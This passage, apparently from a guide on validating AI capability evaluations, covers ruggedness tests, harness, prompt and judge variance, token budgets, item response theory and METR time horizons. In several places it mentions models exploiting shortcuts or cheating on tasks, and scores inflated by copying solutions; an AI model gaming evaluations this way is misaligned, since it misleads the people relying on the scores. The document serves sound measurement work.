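The evaluator runs this experiment on 100 of the tuning tasks and keeps the final tasks out of it. Using tuning tasks slightly favours the tuned prompt. Each run makes one attempt per task. A cross marks a changed setting.

| Run | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | Score (%) |
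| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | | | | | | | | 64 |
| 2 | | | × | | × | × | × | 60 |
| 3 | | × | | × | | × | × | 53 |
| 4 | | × | × | × | × | | | 63 |
| 5 | × | | | × | × | | × | 55 |
| 6 | × | | × | × | | × | | 61 |
| 7 | × | × | | | × | × | | 63 |
| 8 | × | × | × | | | | × | 57 |
| Effect (points) | −1.0 | −1.0 | +1.5 | −3.0 | +1.5 | −0.5 | −6.5 | |

The effect of a change is the average of the four runs with it minus the average of the four runs without it. For the provider (G), runs 2, 3, 5 and 8 average 56.25% and the other four average 62.75%, so the effect is −6.5 points. Every other change appears in two runs of each group, so its effect cancels out.

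Every effect is therefore estimated from all eight runs. One normal run plus seven runs with a single change each would also take eight runs, but each effect would be the difference between two scores and would have twice the standard error.

### Effects that eight runs can't detect

The run-to-run standard deviation is 3 points, so an average of four runs has a standard error of 1.5, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of √(1.5² + 1.5²), or 2.1 points. Any effect within about ±4.2 points, or two standard errors, could be chance. Only the provider effect, at 6.5 points, is clearly outside that range. If none of the seven changes had a real effect, there would be a 30% chance that at least one would fall outside the range, but only about a 1.5% chance that at least one would be as large as 6.5 points.

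The other six results don't show that those changes are harmless. If cutting the budget to 80 steps lowers the score by 3 points, an experiment like this would detect the drop only about three times in ten. OIV says a study should be able to detect an effect before it becomes practically important, and the software-repair test has already used nearly all of its ±10-point allowance. Running each of the eight combinations five times would reduce the standard error to just under 1 point but would take 4,000 attempts, as many as eight full tests.

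For numerical settings, OIV offers an easier way to measure a small effect despite the noise. The evaluator makes a change at least four times as large as the one expected in practice and scales the result down. For example, if other evaluators' computers might be 10% slower, the evaluator can cut the time limit by 40% and divide the effect by four. This assumes that the effect grows linearly with the size of the change, and it doesn't work for a choice between two providers or two prompts.

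ASTM warns that the eight-run design estimates only the separate effect of each factor and can't detect interactions, which are effects that appear only when two changes occur together. A shorter time limit and a busy computer could easily interact, since each may be harmless alone while the two together make correct repairs time out. Suppose this lowers the scores of runs 2 and 7, which have both changes, by 8 points. The time limit and the busy computer would each appear to lower the score by 4 points. The cut to 80 steps would appear to raise it by 4 points, because both of the affected runs had the normal 100 steps.

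If a model seems to repair more faults with fewer steps, the evaluator should suspect an interaction. ASTM describes a remedy called a foldover, in which the evaluator repeats the eight runs with every setting reversed and combines the two sets of results. This cancels false effects like the 4-point gain. The sixteen runs also reduce the standard error to 1.5 points.

### Tolerances when software sets the conditions

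If a ruggedness test shows too much variation, ASTM's remedy is to revise the method with tighter limits on the conditions. The written procedure named the model version but not the endpoint, so the evaluator tightens the provider condition by naming the endpoint that the company will use.

This ruggedness test could have saved the organiser of the four-evaluator study some work, since it took 800 attempts and the study took about 25,600. If half of a group of evaluators use an endpoint that scores 6.5 points lower, that difference alone gives their scores a standard deviation of about 3.3 points, close to the 3.4 points that the study found between evaluators. OIV suggests a similar use for methods whose results depend on the procedure, where a specially designed ruggedness study can give some estimate of the variation between laboratories when nobody has run a collaborative trial.

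Unlike a chemist's settings, the other settings can be reproduced exactly. A heating block set to 95 °C might be at 93 or 97, so the chemist has to know whether two degrees matter. A step limit of 100 is exactly 100 every time, and the evaluator can publish the harness code so that others use the same limit. Fixing such settings takes no extra work, so it makes sense even if the experiment was too noisy to show an effect.

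A fixed setting can still be arbitrary, so the evaluator should report any large effect of changing it along with the score. The evaluator cannot control providers' servers or other people's prompts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites work in which computing infrastructure alone produced standard deviations in accuracy of up to nine points at temperature zero.

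### What happens when the whole harness changes

Replacing the harness is a much bigger change than any of the seven above, since it changes the tools, the context handling and the stopping rules at once. *OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2027) tested agents on 420 office tasks in a simulated company, such as finding the head of a department and switching on that person's out-of-office message. For ten models, it reports results in five harnesses, with two ways of presenting the company's software functions. Across the 20 combinations of model and presentation, the gap between the best and the worst harness had a median of 8.6 points and ranged from 3.5 to 15.4.

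Each configuration ran only once, so the study has no direct estimate of noise. But at a pass rate of about 68% on 420 independent tasks, the standard deviation of a single run can't exceed 2.3 points. With that much noise, the best and worst of five identical runs would differ by about 5 points on average. Seventeen of the 20 gaps were larger than 5 points, so most of them probably reflect real differences between harnesses.

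*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects several larger gaps. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in SEAL, a standardised harness, and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. That 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point spread among the six leading models in SEAL. On a reduced version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent, a harness made for software repair, and 34% in a general-purpose one.

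Zhang and colleagues chose their examples to support the position that the harness often matters at least as much as the model on long tasks, so the examples don't show how large the effect typically is. The scores come from leaderboards, and part of the 9.5-point gap could reflect a selectivity problem if one harness made it easier to copy solutions from the projects' histories.

In *InfoOrgBench*, Ou, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that scores depended much more on the model than on the harness. Their 150 tasks ask an agent to sort 36 to 60 scattered records, such as meeting notes, into a hierarchy of folders. They paired nine models with five harnesses. Averaged over the models, each harness raised or lowered the score by less than 1 point, while the models' averages spanned 27.2 points. Three identical runs of one system differed by up to 0.4 points, so Ou and colleagues treat most of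 the harness effects as comparable to run-to-run noise.

### Why the harness studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies summarise their results. If a harness helps some models and hurts others, the average over models can be close to zero. Liu and colleagues saw this when they compared showing a model every available function from the start with having it search for the functions it needs. Across 50 matched pairs, searching had a median advantage of 1.1 points, but the differences ranged from −9.6 to +11.2. Some of that spread is chance, as each configuration ran once.

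Summarising both studies the same way narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The median difference between a model's best and worst harness is about 1.9 points in Ou and colleagues' results and 8.6 in *OfficePrism*.

The tasks probably explain much of the rest. An agent in *OfficePrism* has to choose among 135 to 198 functions, and it passes only if both its answer and the final state of the company's database are right, so one badly handled call can fail the task. The folder tasks give partial credit and need only a few simple operations, and the hard part is deciding which records belong together. A harness controls how a model sees its tools and recovers from errors, which matters more in the office tasks. Neither study tested this explanation, but running both sets of tasks in the same five harnesses would test it.

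The choice of models also affects any claim that the model matters more than the harness. Ou and colleagues compared small, cheap models with a leading one, so the scores were bound to differ widely. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to long tasks and to models of similar ability. *OfficePrism* falls in between. Its ten models have median scores from 61.9% to 72.5%, a spread not much wider than a typical harness gap.

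Models don't always score highest in a harness built by their own developer, so that may not explain the Claude Code result. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had its lowest average folder score, 80.9, in OpenAI's Codex harness and its highest, 83.2, in DeepSeek's.

An evaluator therefore can't reuse someone else's measurement of the harness effect, and a ruggedness test on one model is weak evidence about another. For the software-repair test, the evaluator should repeat the eight runs on each of the three models in the validation plan.

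### Changing the prompt

Rewording a prompt often matters less than changing a harness. Messing compared four wordings of the prompt for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. But Messing also cites an experiment in which changing only the prompt's formatting produced a 76-point spread in accuracy.

If evaluators could reasonably have used any of several prompts, the choice adds a third term to the variance formula for repeated runs:

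variance of the score = B/n + W/(nR) + S/k

Here S is the variance between equally reasonable prompts and k is the number of prompts averaged over. With a single prompt, adding tasks or runs does not reduce S. If equally good prompts differ with a standard deviation of 3 points, a score from one prompt has a standard error of at least 3 points, even on a million tasks. Messing showed in simulations that a 95% interval that omits such terms contains the true value less often as the test grows, because the interval narrows around a value that may be off.

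Messing recommends running a small pilot that crosses the settings likely to vary in practice, estimating the variance from each, and spending the budget on the largest source. On MMLU, about 80% of the variance came from the choice of questions, so adding questions helped most. On a safety benchmark with three judges, prompt wording contributed under 0.5% of the variance and the choice of judge contributed 43.8%.

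### Changing the judge

To test an LLM judge's robustness, an evaluator keeps the answers fixed and changes only how the judge marks them. Yorke (2026) did this in *Behind Aggregate Scores* with 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answer to each prompt with a baseline model's answer. GPT-4.1 judged the same pairs of answers at temperature zero in eight set-ups. These covered every combination of three choices with two options each: the judging criteria, whether the judge reasons before its verdict, and whether the instructions describe the task as coding assistance. Yorke ran the default set-up three times and each of the others twice.

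| Change to the default set-up | Change in score (0–100 scale) | Prompts with a different outcome | Excess over unchanged reruns (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | About 1 | 21.2% | |
| Coding description added | +0.47 | 23.3% | 3.8 |
| Accuracy put first in the criteria | −0.49 | 26.9% | 6.7 |
| Verdict without reasoning | −4.09 | 41.6% | 28.2 |

An outcome is a win, a tie or a loss for the tested model. The last column is the rate at which the two set-ups disagree with each other, minus the average rate at which they disagree with their own reruns. Without reasoning, the judge changed only 5.6% of its outcomes when rerun, so the excess is 41.6 − (21.2 + 5.6)/2 = 28.2 percentage points.

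An unchanged rerun moved the score by only about a point because the changes in individual outcomes mostly cancelled out. Between the first two default runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 in favour of the tested model and 49 in favour of the baseline. In a separate set of runs, replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge moved the score by only 0.18 points but changed the outcome on 38.3% of prompts. The two judges are therefore nearly interchangeable for comparing two models but not for flagging individual answers for a safety review, a difference the score alone doesn't show. Even a shift of about a point can change a model's rank on a crowded leaderboard. The three default runs put the tested model 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28.

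The set-up without reasoning also shows why choosing a judge for its repeatability can be risky. Its reruns agreed far better than the default's, but it called 43.5% of prompts a tie, compared with 18.5% for the default. Only human marks could show which set-up is more accurate.

A different judge can also be consistently stricter or more lenient. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark marked from 1 to 10, and each then marked all the answers. A judge's offset for a model is its average mark for that model minus the whole panel's average. The variance of these offsets ranged from 0.34 to 0.95 across the models being marked, a standard deviation of about 0.6 to 1.0 marks.

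Adding more questions doesn't reduce an offset. With one judge and one answer per question, the offsets accounted for more than 94% of the variance in each model's score. Three different models came first, depending on the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B tied for first when it was the judge but came last on the panel's average.

Fixing one judge in the written procedure would make scores easier to reproduce, but every score would then include that judge's offset. Zhu and colleagues instead shuffle the questions and rotate the judges, so that the first answer goes to one judge, the next to another, and so on. The judges' average offsets then cancel, with no more judge calls than a single judge would need. With five calls per question, a single judge disagreed with the full panel about the top model in 51% of simulated evaluations, and rotation reduced this to 20%. Rotation can't remove an error that all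 the judges share, such as a preference for long answers.

Evaluators also need to measure the offsets again for each test. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench but one of the harshest on MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations.

### When a higher score is better elicitation

Chemists look for conditions where small changes don't affect the result. Suppose that the lead result is 8.4 micrograms per litre after 10 minutes of heating in acid, and 9.4 after 20, 30 or 40 minutes. The chemist sets the time at 30 minutes, because a few minutes either way make no difference. The plateau also suggests that the acid has released all the lead it will. If the result has no plateau for some condition, the chemist controls that condition tightly.

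A test of a model's maximum capability has a different aim. If a new tool raises the score and there is no sign of shortcuts in the logs, the model could do more than the old procedure revealed. The evaluator should then adopt the tool, because fixing the old procedure more tightly would keep the results repeatable but understate the model's capability.

The right response to a ruggedness result therefore depends on what the test is for.

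| Result | Company testing typical performance | Government testing maximum capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An extra tool raises the score | Add the tool only if the company's own harness will have it | Add the tool |
| Rewording the prompt changes the score | Count the spread between reasonable prompts as uncertainty | Keep the best prompt and look for better ones |
| A cloud copy of the model scores lower | Test the endpoint that the company will use | Test the endpoint with the higher score |
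| A larger budget raises the score | Test at the budget that the company will pay for | Report scores at several budgets |

A higher score after a change can be misleading. Keeping the best of seven changes tunes the procedure to the tasks tested, so the evaluator has to confirm the gain on fresh tasks before adopting the change and revalidating the method. Longer attempts can also raise the score by giving the model more time to find a shortcut.

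### Token budgets and curves

The amount of computing a model may use often has no flat stretch within reach. Suppose the evaluator removes the step limit, caps each attempt at a number of tokens instead, and runs two models five times at each of five budgets. The scores, in percent, might be:

| Tokens per attempt (millions) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model P | 49 | 56 | 62 | 67 | 71 |
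| Model Q | 58 | 62 | 65 | 66 | 66 |

Model Q levels off at about 66%, and the evaluator can report that figure together with the budget needed to reach it. Model P is still improving at 4 million tokens. Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points on these tasks, so P's gain from the last doubling is 4 ± 3.7 points, barely more than chance. All five scores together give much stronger evidence that P is improving, since a straight line through them rises by 5.5 points per doubling, give or take about 0.8.

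The ranking of P and Q depends on the token budget, so no single number describes the comparison. Q is ahead at 1 million tokens or less, the two are about level at 2 million, and P is ahead at 4 million. The budget can also affect the company's decision. The scorer correction raises P's scores of 62% and 67% to 67.8% and 73.6%, which fall on either side of the 70% line, although with an uncertainty of ±10 points neither is clearly above or below it.

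Unless the decision already fixes the budget, an evaluator should report the whole curve when scores are still rising at the largest budget it can test, or when the curves of two models cross. The company can work out what a repair is worth, set a limit of, say, 1 million tokens, and use the score at that limit. A government can't know how much a determined attacker would spend, so it needs the curve and a plain statement that 71% isn't P's maximum score. Extending the curve to 16 million tokens would be a guess, because P's gains shrink with each doubling of the budget.

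A curve can also flatten for reasons unrelated to the model. If the harness still stopped every attempt at 100 steps, extra tokens would soon have no effect, and the evaluator would mistake the step limit for the model's ceiling. Before accepting a flat stretch, the evaluator has to check the logs to see whether failed attempts ended because the model stopped on its own or because they hit another limit.

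Real scores don't always rise with the budget. Ou and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Terra at high instead of medium reasoning effort, which used 12% more tokens and changed the folder score by −1.0 points (95% interval −3.0 to +0.7). This is weak evidence about what doubling the budget would do, because even at P's rate of 5.5 points per doubling, 12% more tokens would add less than 1 point. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 used about a fifth as many tokens as GPT-6.1 Sol to sort the same issue threads and scored 3.2 points lower.

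An evaluator can measure a full curve by running every attempt with a budget of 4 million tokens and recording how many tokens the model had used when it submitted its repair. A correct repair submitted after 0.8 million tokens then counts as a success at every budget from 1 million up, so the full curve needn't take five times as much compute as one score. This works only if the model isn't told its budget, because a model told it has 1 million tokens may work faster than one told it has 4 million.

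## Working range: tests that are too easy or too hard

A ruggedness test on tap water with 9 micrograms of lead per litre gives little evidence about how the method performs at 0.5 or 50 micrograms per litre. The laboratory also has to find the working range, the span of concentrations over which its results have an acceptable uncertainty.

### The calibration line for lead

The chemist prepares calibrators, which are solutions with known concentrations of lead, and plots the instrument's signal against concentration. OIV recommends at least six calibrators, evenly spaced over 0 to 150% of the expected concentration, with each measured at least twice in random order. If the chemist measured them from weakest to strongest, an instrument that slowly lost sensitivity would make the plot curve even if the method were sound.

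Suppose the tap water rarely contains more than 13 micrograms per litre of the substance being measured. The chemist uses six calibrators covering 0 to 20, and adds two stronger ones to find where the response stops being linear.

| Lead (micrograms per litre) | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signal (counts) | 50 | 850 | 1,650 | 2,450 | 3,250 | 4,050 | 4,700 | 5,200 |

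Up to 20 micrograms, each extra microgram adds 200 counts. Above that, the detector responds less to each extra microgram, and the chemist would report a solution of 28 as 25.8. To check for a bend like this, the chemist fits one straight line to all eight points and plots how far each point lies from it. Here the points lie below the line at both ends and above it in the middle. The correlation coefficient, a common measure of how closely points follow a line, is 0.998 despite the bend. OIV calls the coefficient misleading and says laboratories shouldn't use it to test for linearity.

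The lower limit comes from measuring blanks repeatedly. Suppose the results have a standard deviation of 0.1 micrograms per litre. By a common convention, the lowest concentration the method can detect is three times that figure, and the lowest it can measure acceptably is ten times, or 1 microgram per litre. The working range is therefore 1 to 20 micrograms per litre. The chemist reports a weaker sample as "less than 1", and dilutes a stronger one with pure water and measures it again.

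### Difficulty estimated from results

Nobody can prepare a set of models with known abilities, but an evaluator can arrange tasks by difficulty. One way to do this is item response theory, a family of statistical methods from educational testing. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe it as a way of learning test-takers' abilities and the difficulty of the items jointly from the results. In its simplest form:

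chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Ability and difficulty are both measured in logits. A success rate *p* corresponds to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) logits, so a model has a 50% chance of success on a task whose difficulty equals its ability, 73% if its ability is one logit higher, 88% at two logits and 95% at three. The chance of success plotted against ability is an S-shaped logistic curve, steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends.

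The evaluator runs several models on the same tasks and finds the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Tasks that most models fail get a high difficulty, and models that solve them get a high ability. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions, so the evaluator must choose a zero point, such as the average task difficulty. The statistical models that Keller and colleagues used to estimate generalised accuracy also estimate difficulty.

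School examiners may have results from thousands of pupils, but AI evaluators often have results from only a few dozen models or fewer, many of them closely related. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) cites simulations in which small or clustered samples of models gave unstable difficulty estimates and rankings.

The method also assumes that the same tasks are hard for every model. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses item response theory to combine many benchmarks, shows where this assumption fails. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee reports overall scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads, 167 to 164. The overall score would mislead a company buying a model to repair software.

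### The range of a 100-task test

A test has a ceiling effect when nearly all its tasks are too easy for a model, and a floor effect when nearly all are too hard. Item response theory shows how much each effect reduces the test's precision.

Take 100 equally hard tasks with one attempt at each. The standard error of the score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/100). To convert it into logits, the evaluator divides by the slope of the logistic curve, which is *p*(1 − *p*), just as the chemist divides counts by 200 to get micrograms. The result is:

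standard error of ability = 1 / √(100 × *p*(1 − *p*))

| Score | Standard error of the score (points) | Standard error of ability (logits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.20 |
| 10% or 90% | 3.0 | 0.33 |
| 97% | 1.7 | 0.59 |

As scores approach 0% or 100%, the percentage gets more precise but the ability estimate gets less precise. A rise from 50% to 63% and a rise from 95% to 97% are both gains of about 0.53 logits. On a 100-task test, the first rise is 1.9 times the standard error of the difference between the two scores, while the second is only 0.7 times.

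The evaluator sets the working range of the software-repair test at 10% to 90%. At those limits the standard error is two-thirds larger than its minimum, and it rises quickly beyond them. The limits are a convention, like the chemist's ten standard deviations, and 5% to 95% would also be defensible for a user who could accept a standard error of 0.46 logits.

Real tasks vary in difficulty, which widens the range of abilities a test can measure but makes it less precise in the middle. Suppose the difficulties of 100 tasks are spread evenly from 3 logits below the average to 3 above. For a model whose ability matches the average difficulty, the standard error is 0.26, compared with 0.20 if all the tasks were equally hard. For a model 4 logits above the average difficulty, it is 0.47 instead of 0.75.

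The software-repair tasks are spread out in this way, since the model passed 41 of them on all five runs and failed 20 on all five. Those 61 tasks add little information about its ability. The average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the tasks is the within-task variance W from the repeatability experiment, 0.093, so one run gives a standard error of 1/√(100 × 0.093), or 0.33 logits. A set of 100 equally hard tasks would give the same standard error at a score of 90%, although this model scored 62%. Five runs reduce the standard error to 0.15, provided the evaluator already knows the task difficulties.

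Scorer errors shift the raw-score limits of the working range. The test code passes 3% of broken repairs and rejects 10% of correct ones, so a perfect model would score only 90%. The range of 10% to 90% refers to the corrected success rate, which corresponds to raw scores of about 12% to 81% by the formula for scorer errors. A raw score of 83% is therefore outside the range, even though it is below 90%, because it corresponds to a corrected rate of 92%.

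A result above the range can still settle the company's decision, because a model that repairs more than 90% of the faults is clearly over the 70% line. But the test can't show which of two such models is better.

Even a score of zero is uncertain. A model that succeeds on 3% of tasks would fail all 100 about one time in twenty, so the evaluator should report 100 failures as "below 3%", as the chemist reports "less than 1". With only 20 tasks, the limit is 14%, which may be far too high for a government that wants to rule out a dangerous capability. Running each task five times hardly helps, because the model may fail the same tasks every time. A zero score also can't be converted into an ability estimate, because any sufficiently low ability would produce it. On the software-repair test, a model that submitted only broken repairs would still score about 3% because the test code would accept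 some of them, so a score has to be clearly above 3% to show any ability.

### Human working time as the scale

The other stand-in for concentration is the time a skilled person needs to complete the task, which evaluators can measure without running any model. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this approach, which METR uses for its time horizons.

METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs 2 hours and another 8, the length of the task is √(2 × 8), or 4 hours. METR then runs the model on every task several times, marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and fits a logistic curve:

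chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−β(ln *h* − ln *t*))

Here *t* is the length of the task, and METR fits *h* and β to the model's results. This is the item response theory formula with ln *h* as the ability, ln *t* as the difficulty, and β as the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task of length *h*, so *h* is its 50% time horizon. Its 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

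If *h* is 4 hours and β is 0.6, the model would pass about 70% of one-hour tasks and 30% of 16-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be 24 minutes.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. At a model's 50% horizon, its chance of success on an individual task can still be far from 50%. METR puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

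### Why METR's range ends at 16 hours

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite of tasks, mainly to measure stronger models.

| | March 2025 suite | January 2026 suite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |

The additional long tasks narrowed the uncertainty at the top of the range. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the 95% interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But the suite still has no task longer than 30 hours. When a model passes most of the tasks, few results show where its success rate falls to 50%, so the estimate depends on the shape METR assumes for the curve. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. METR's alternative figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, which range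 from 11 hours to over 270 depending on how it counts cheating, are mostly above that limit.

In a March note, METR (2026) demonstrated the problem with Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours. The model had failed a few attempts at very short tasks. When METR changed all failures on tasks under 15 minutes to passes, the estimate fell to 9 hours. The failures had flattened the fitted curve. Changing them to passes made it steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length, and a strictly better performance gave a lower horizon.

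Gaps in the middle of a suite can cause similar problems. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's original horizon was 59 minutes, although it passed about 60% of the one- to two-hour tasks. Its failure on every two- to four-hour task lowered the whole curve.

### The March 2026 correction

METR's fitting procedure originally included a penalty on β², a common technique called regularisation that is used to keep a fit from becoming extreme. The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow, which raised the 50% horizon for strong models and tended to lower it for weak ones. When METR removed the effect on March 3, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less.

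The note then tries other reasonable analyses, most of which lower the estimates further.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
| --- | --- |
| Fit a different curve | Down by up to 35% for recent models |
| Leave out the publicly available tasks | Down 40% for Claude Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for others |
| Count tasks longer than 8 hours as 8 hours | Down 10–15% for recent models |
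| Adjust for errors in the task lengths | Down roughly 25–40% for Claude Opus 4.6, with great uncertainty |

The 40% drop comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, a group of only five tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Most of the changes leave the estimates within METR's intervals, which often range from half to double the estimate. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any choice of analysis.

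The task lengths are the weakest part of the scale. According to METR, 80% of individual people's times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. This is like a chemist using a calibrator labelled 20 micrograms that might contain anything from 7 to 60. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of tasks rely on an expert's estimate because measured times were missing or unsound, and that 26 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more have only estimates. Errors also don't cancel at the top of the range, because the tasks with the longest recorded lengths are disproportionately those recorded as too long. Horizons near the limit are therefore probably too long.

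One of the main researchers behind the original paper, writing for METR (2026), says that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

### Why linearity has no direct counterpart

A chemist can check that an instrument's signal rises in a straight line with concentration because the chemist sets the concentration independently, using a balance and a flask. Going from 4 to 8 micrograms adds the same amount of lead as going from 16 to 20. Ability in logits has no such independent measure. Evaluators estimate it from the same passes and failures they would use to check for a straight line, and the logistic curve defines what counts as an equal step. A different S-shaped curve might fit the data about as well, but it would change the distances between models.

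Human time comes from outside the test, so it allows a partial check of whether difficulty for models rises evenly with the logarithm of human time, as METR's formula assumes. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models by letting difficulty follow any smooth curve that never falls as tasks get longer. The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. Difficulty therefore rises much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The curve also predicted held-out results better than a straight-line version with the same slope for every model, which itself improved on METR's standard method.

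A lead detector with a flat stretch in its response curve would give almost the same reading for 2 micrograms and 30. A chemist would restrict the range or use a different detector. An evaluator can also use the fitted curve to convert the time a task takes a person into its difficulty for a model. This conversion applies only to the tasks used to fit the curve, because what makes a task long for a person may not make it hard for a model.

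OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on tasks that take humans two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. A separate breakdown by type of work puts their success rate at 79% on tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but 25% on those that involved writing code for running models. These are internal estimates, and they don't show whether the coding tasks were also longer. The 46% rate is hard to reconcile with METR's time horizons of many hours unless METR's tasks are easier than OpenAI's tasks of the same length. METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work, with clear success criteria that software can check.

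### Tests that models outgrow

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls a test saturated when its scores no longer usefully separate the highest-scoring models. AI models can improve enough to saturate a capability test within months, a problem that lead tests for tap water don't have.

When METR released its enlarged suite in late January 2026, relatively few of the tasks were too hard for the latest models. METR added its notice about values above 16 hours in early May.

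Even a test that starts out very hard may be useful for less than a year. Suppose the best score on 100 equally hard tasks rises from 5% to 97% in 14 months. If the leading model's ability rises steadily in logits, the best score is between 10% and 90% for less than ten of those months. At 97%, the standard error of the ability estimate is 0.59 logits, so the evaluator could hardly use the test to tell whether the next model was better.

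A chemist can dilute a sample that is above the working range, but an evaluator whose tasks are too easy for a model needs harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues took that route in METR's November 2026 update, as they report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an account in MIT Technology Review, says that the update includes tasks far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Such tasks extend the range upward, but people have to mark them, so the evaluator also has to measure how consistent the marking is.

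New tasks also change the scale. METR's move to the January suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. Costa compared the two suites on seven models and found more than a uniform shift. If one model's horizon was twice another's on the old suite, it was on average about 2.3 times as long on the new one. The 95% interval is about 2.0 to 2.6, so the stretch could be slight. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure in the slope of the line between the two logarithmic scales would take about 31 models measured on both suites, more than almost any evaluator could manage.

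For the software-repair test, the evaluator adds a range check to the 50 tuning tasks that every new model attempts first. A model that passes more than 40 of them may be above the test's working range. While the leading model is still well inside that range, the evaluator starts collecting harder faults, then runs the three validation models and the frozen control model on both the old and new sets. Four models are too few to convert old scores into new ones, so the evaluator reports the two sets separately rather than as one trend.

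## The validation report, worked through

The evaluator of the software-repair test now has results for all six performance characteristics, but still has to state whether the method is good enough for the company's decision and leave a record that someone else can check.

### What a laboratory has to record

Clause 7.2.2.4 of ISO/IEC 17025, as described in *Validation of Methods*, requires a laboratory to keep five records:

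- the validation procedure it used
- the specification of the requirements
- the determination of the method's performance characteristics
- the results
- a statement on the validity of the method, detailing its fitness for the intended use

A laboratory can judge whether a scatter of 0.3 micrograms per litre is good or bad only by comparing it with a requirement. It makes that comparison in the final statement, so the customer doesn't have to.

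The clause doesn't prescribe a layout. Barwick offers one that a laboratory half fills in before the experiments and completes afterwards, so the plan becomes the report. It goes beyond ISO's list. The laboratory has to justify leaving out any characteristic and say where each target came from, such as a regulation, a similar method known to be good enough, or the best that current methods can do. Someone signs the plan before the experiments and the report after them. The last box is for lessons learned, such as which steps need the most care.

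The title also follows a pattern, "the determination of A in the presence of B in C using D". A is the quantity, B is any interference the method can cope with, C is the type of sample and D is the technique. For the software-repair test, the title might be "Determination of the success rate on minor software faults, in the presence of disabled checks, in three named language models, using harness 1.0 and hidden tests". The evaluator can't add memorised repairs to B, because it hasn't shown that the method copes with them.

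The *Validation Report Template* (2019) from the UK's National Institute for Biological Standards and Control (NIBSC) ends the section on each criterion with a pass or fail. If the method fails, the laboratory has to explain the effect on its results, for example whether one type of sample is now out of scope or the whole method needs a redesign.

### What AI evaluation reports disclose

The closest American guidance on reporting benchmark results is the draft AI 800-2, which NIST released in January 2026 for technical staff who evaluate AI systems. Its third part covers analysis and reporting. According to Princeton University's comment, the draft recommends quantifying uncertainty, sharing evaluation details and data, and qualifying claims. It names two sources of variation, chance in the model's answers and the choice of test items. It also warns that the analysis may not account for other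 sources, such as the prompt format or the task environment. An evaluator could therefore follow the draft and publish an uncertainty interval that leaves out the differences between evaluators.

In *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) propose templates for describing models and datasets. NIST published this draft in July as AI 300-1 and plans to submit the final version as a proposal for a voluntary international standard. In the basic template for models, the evaluation field is optional. The stricter default profile recommends it, but a document can leave the field empty and still conform. Results on robustness and on the reproducibility of scores are optional in both.

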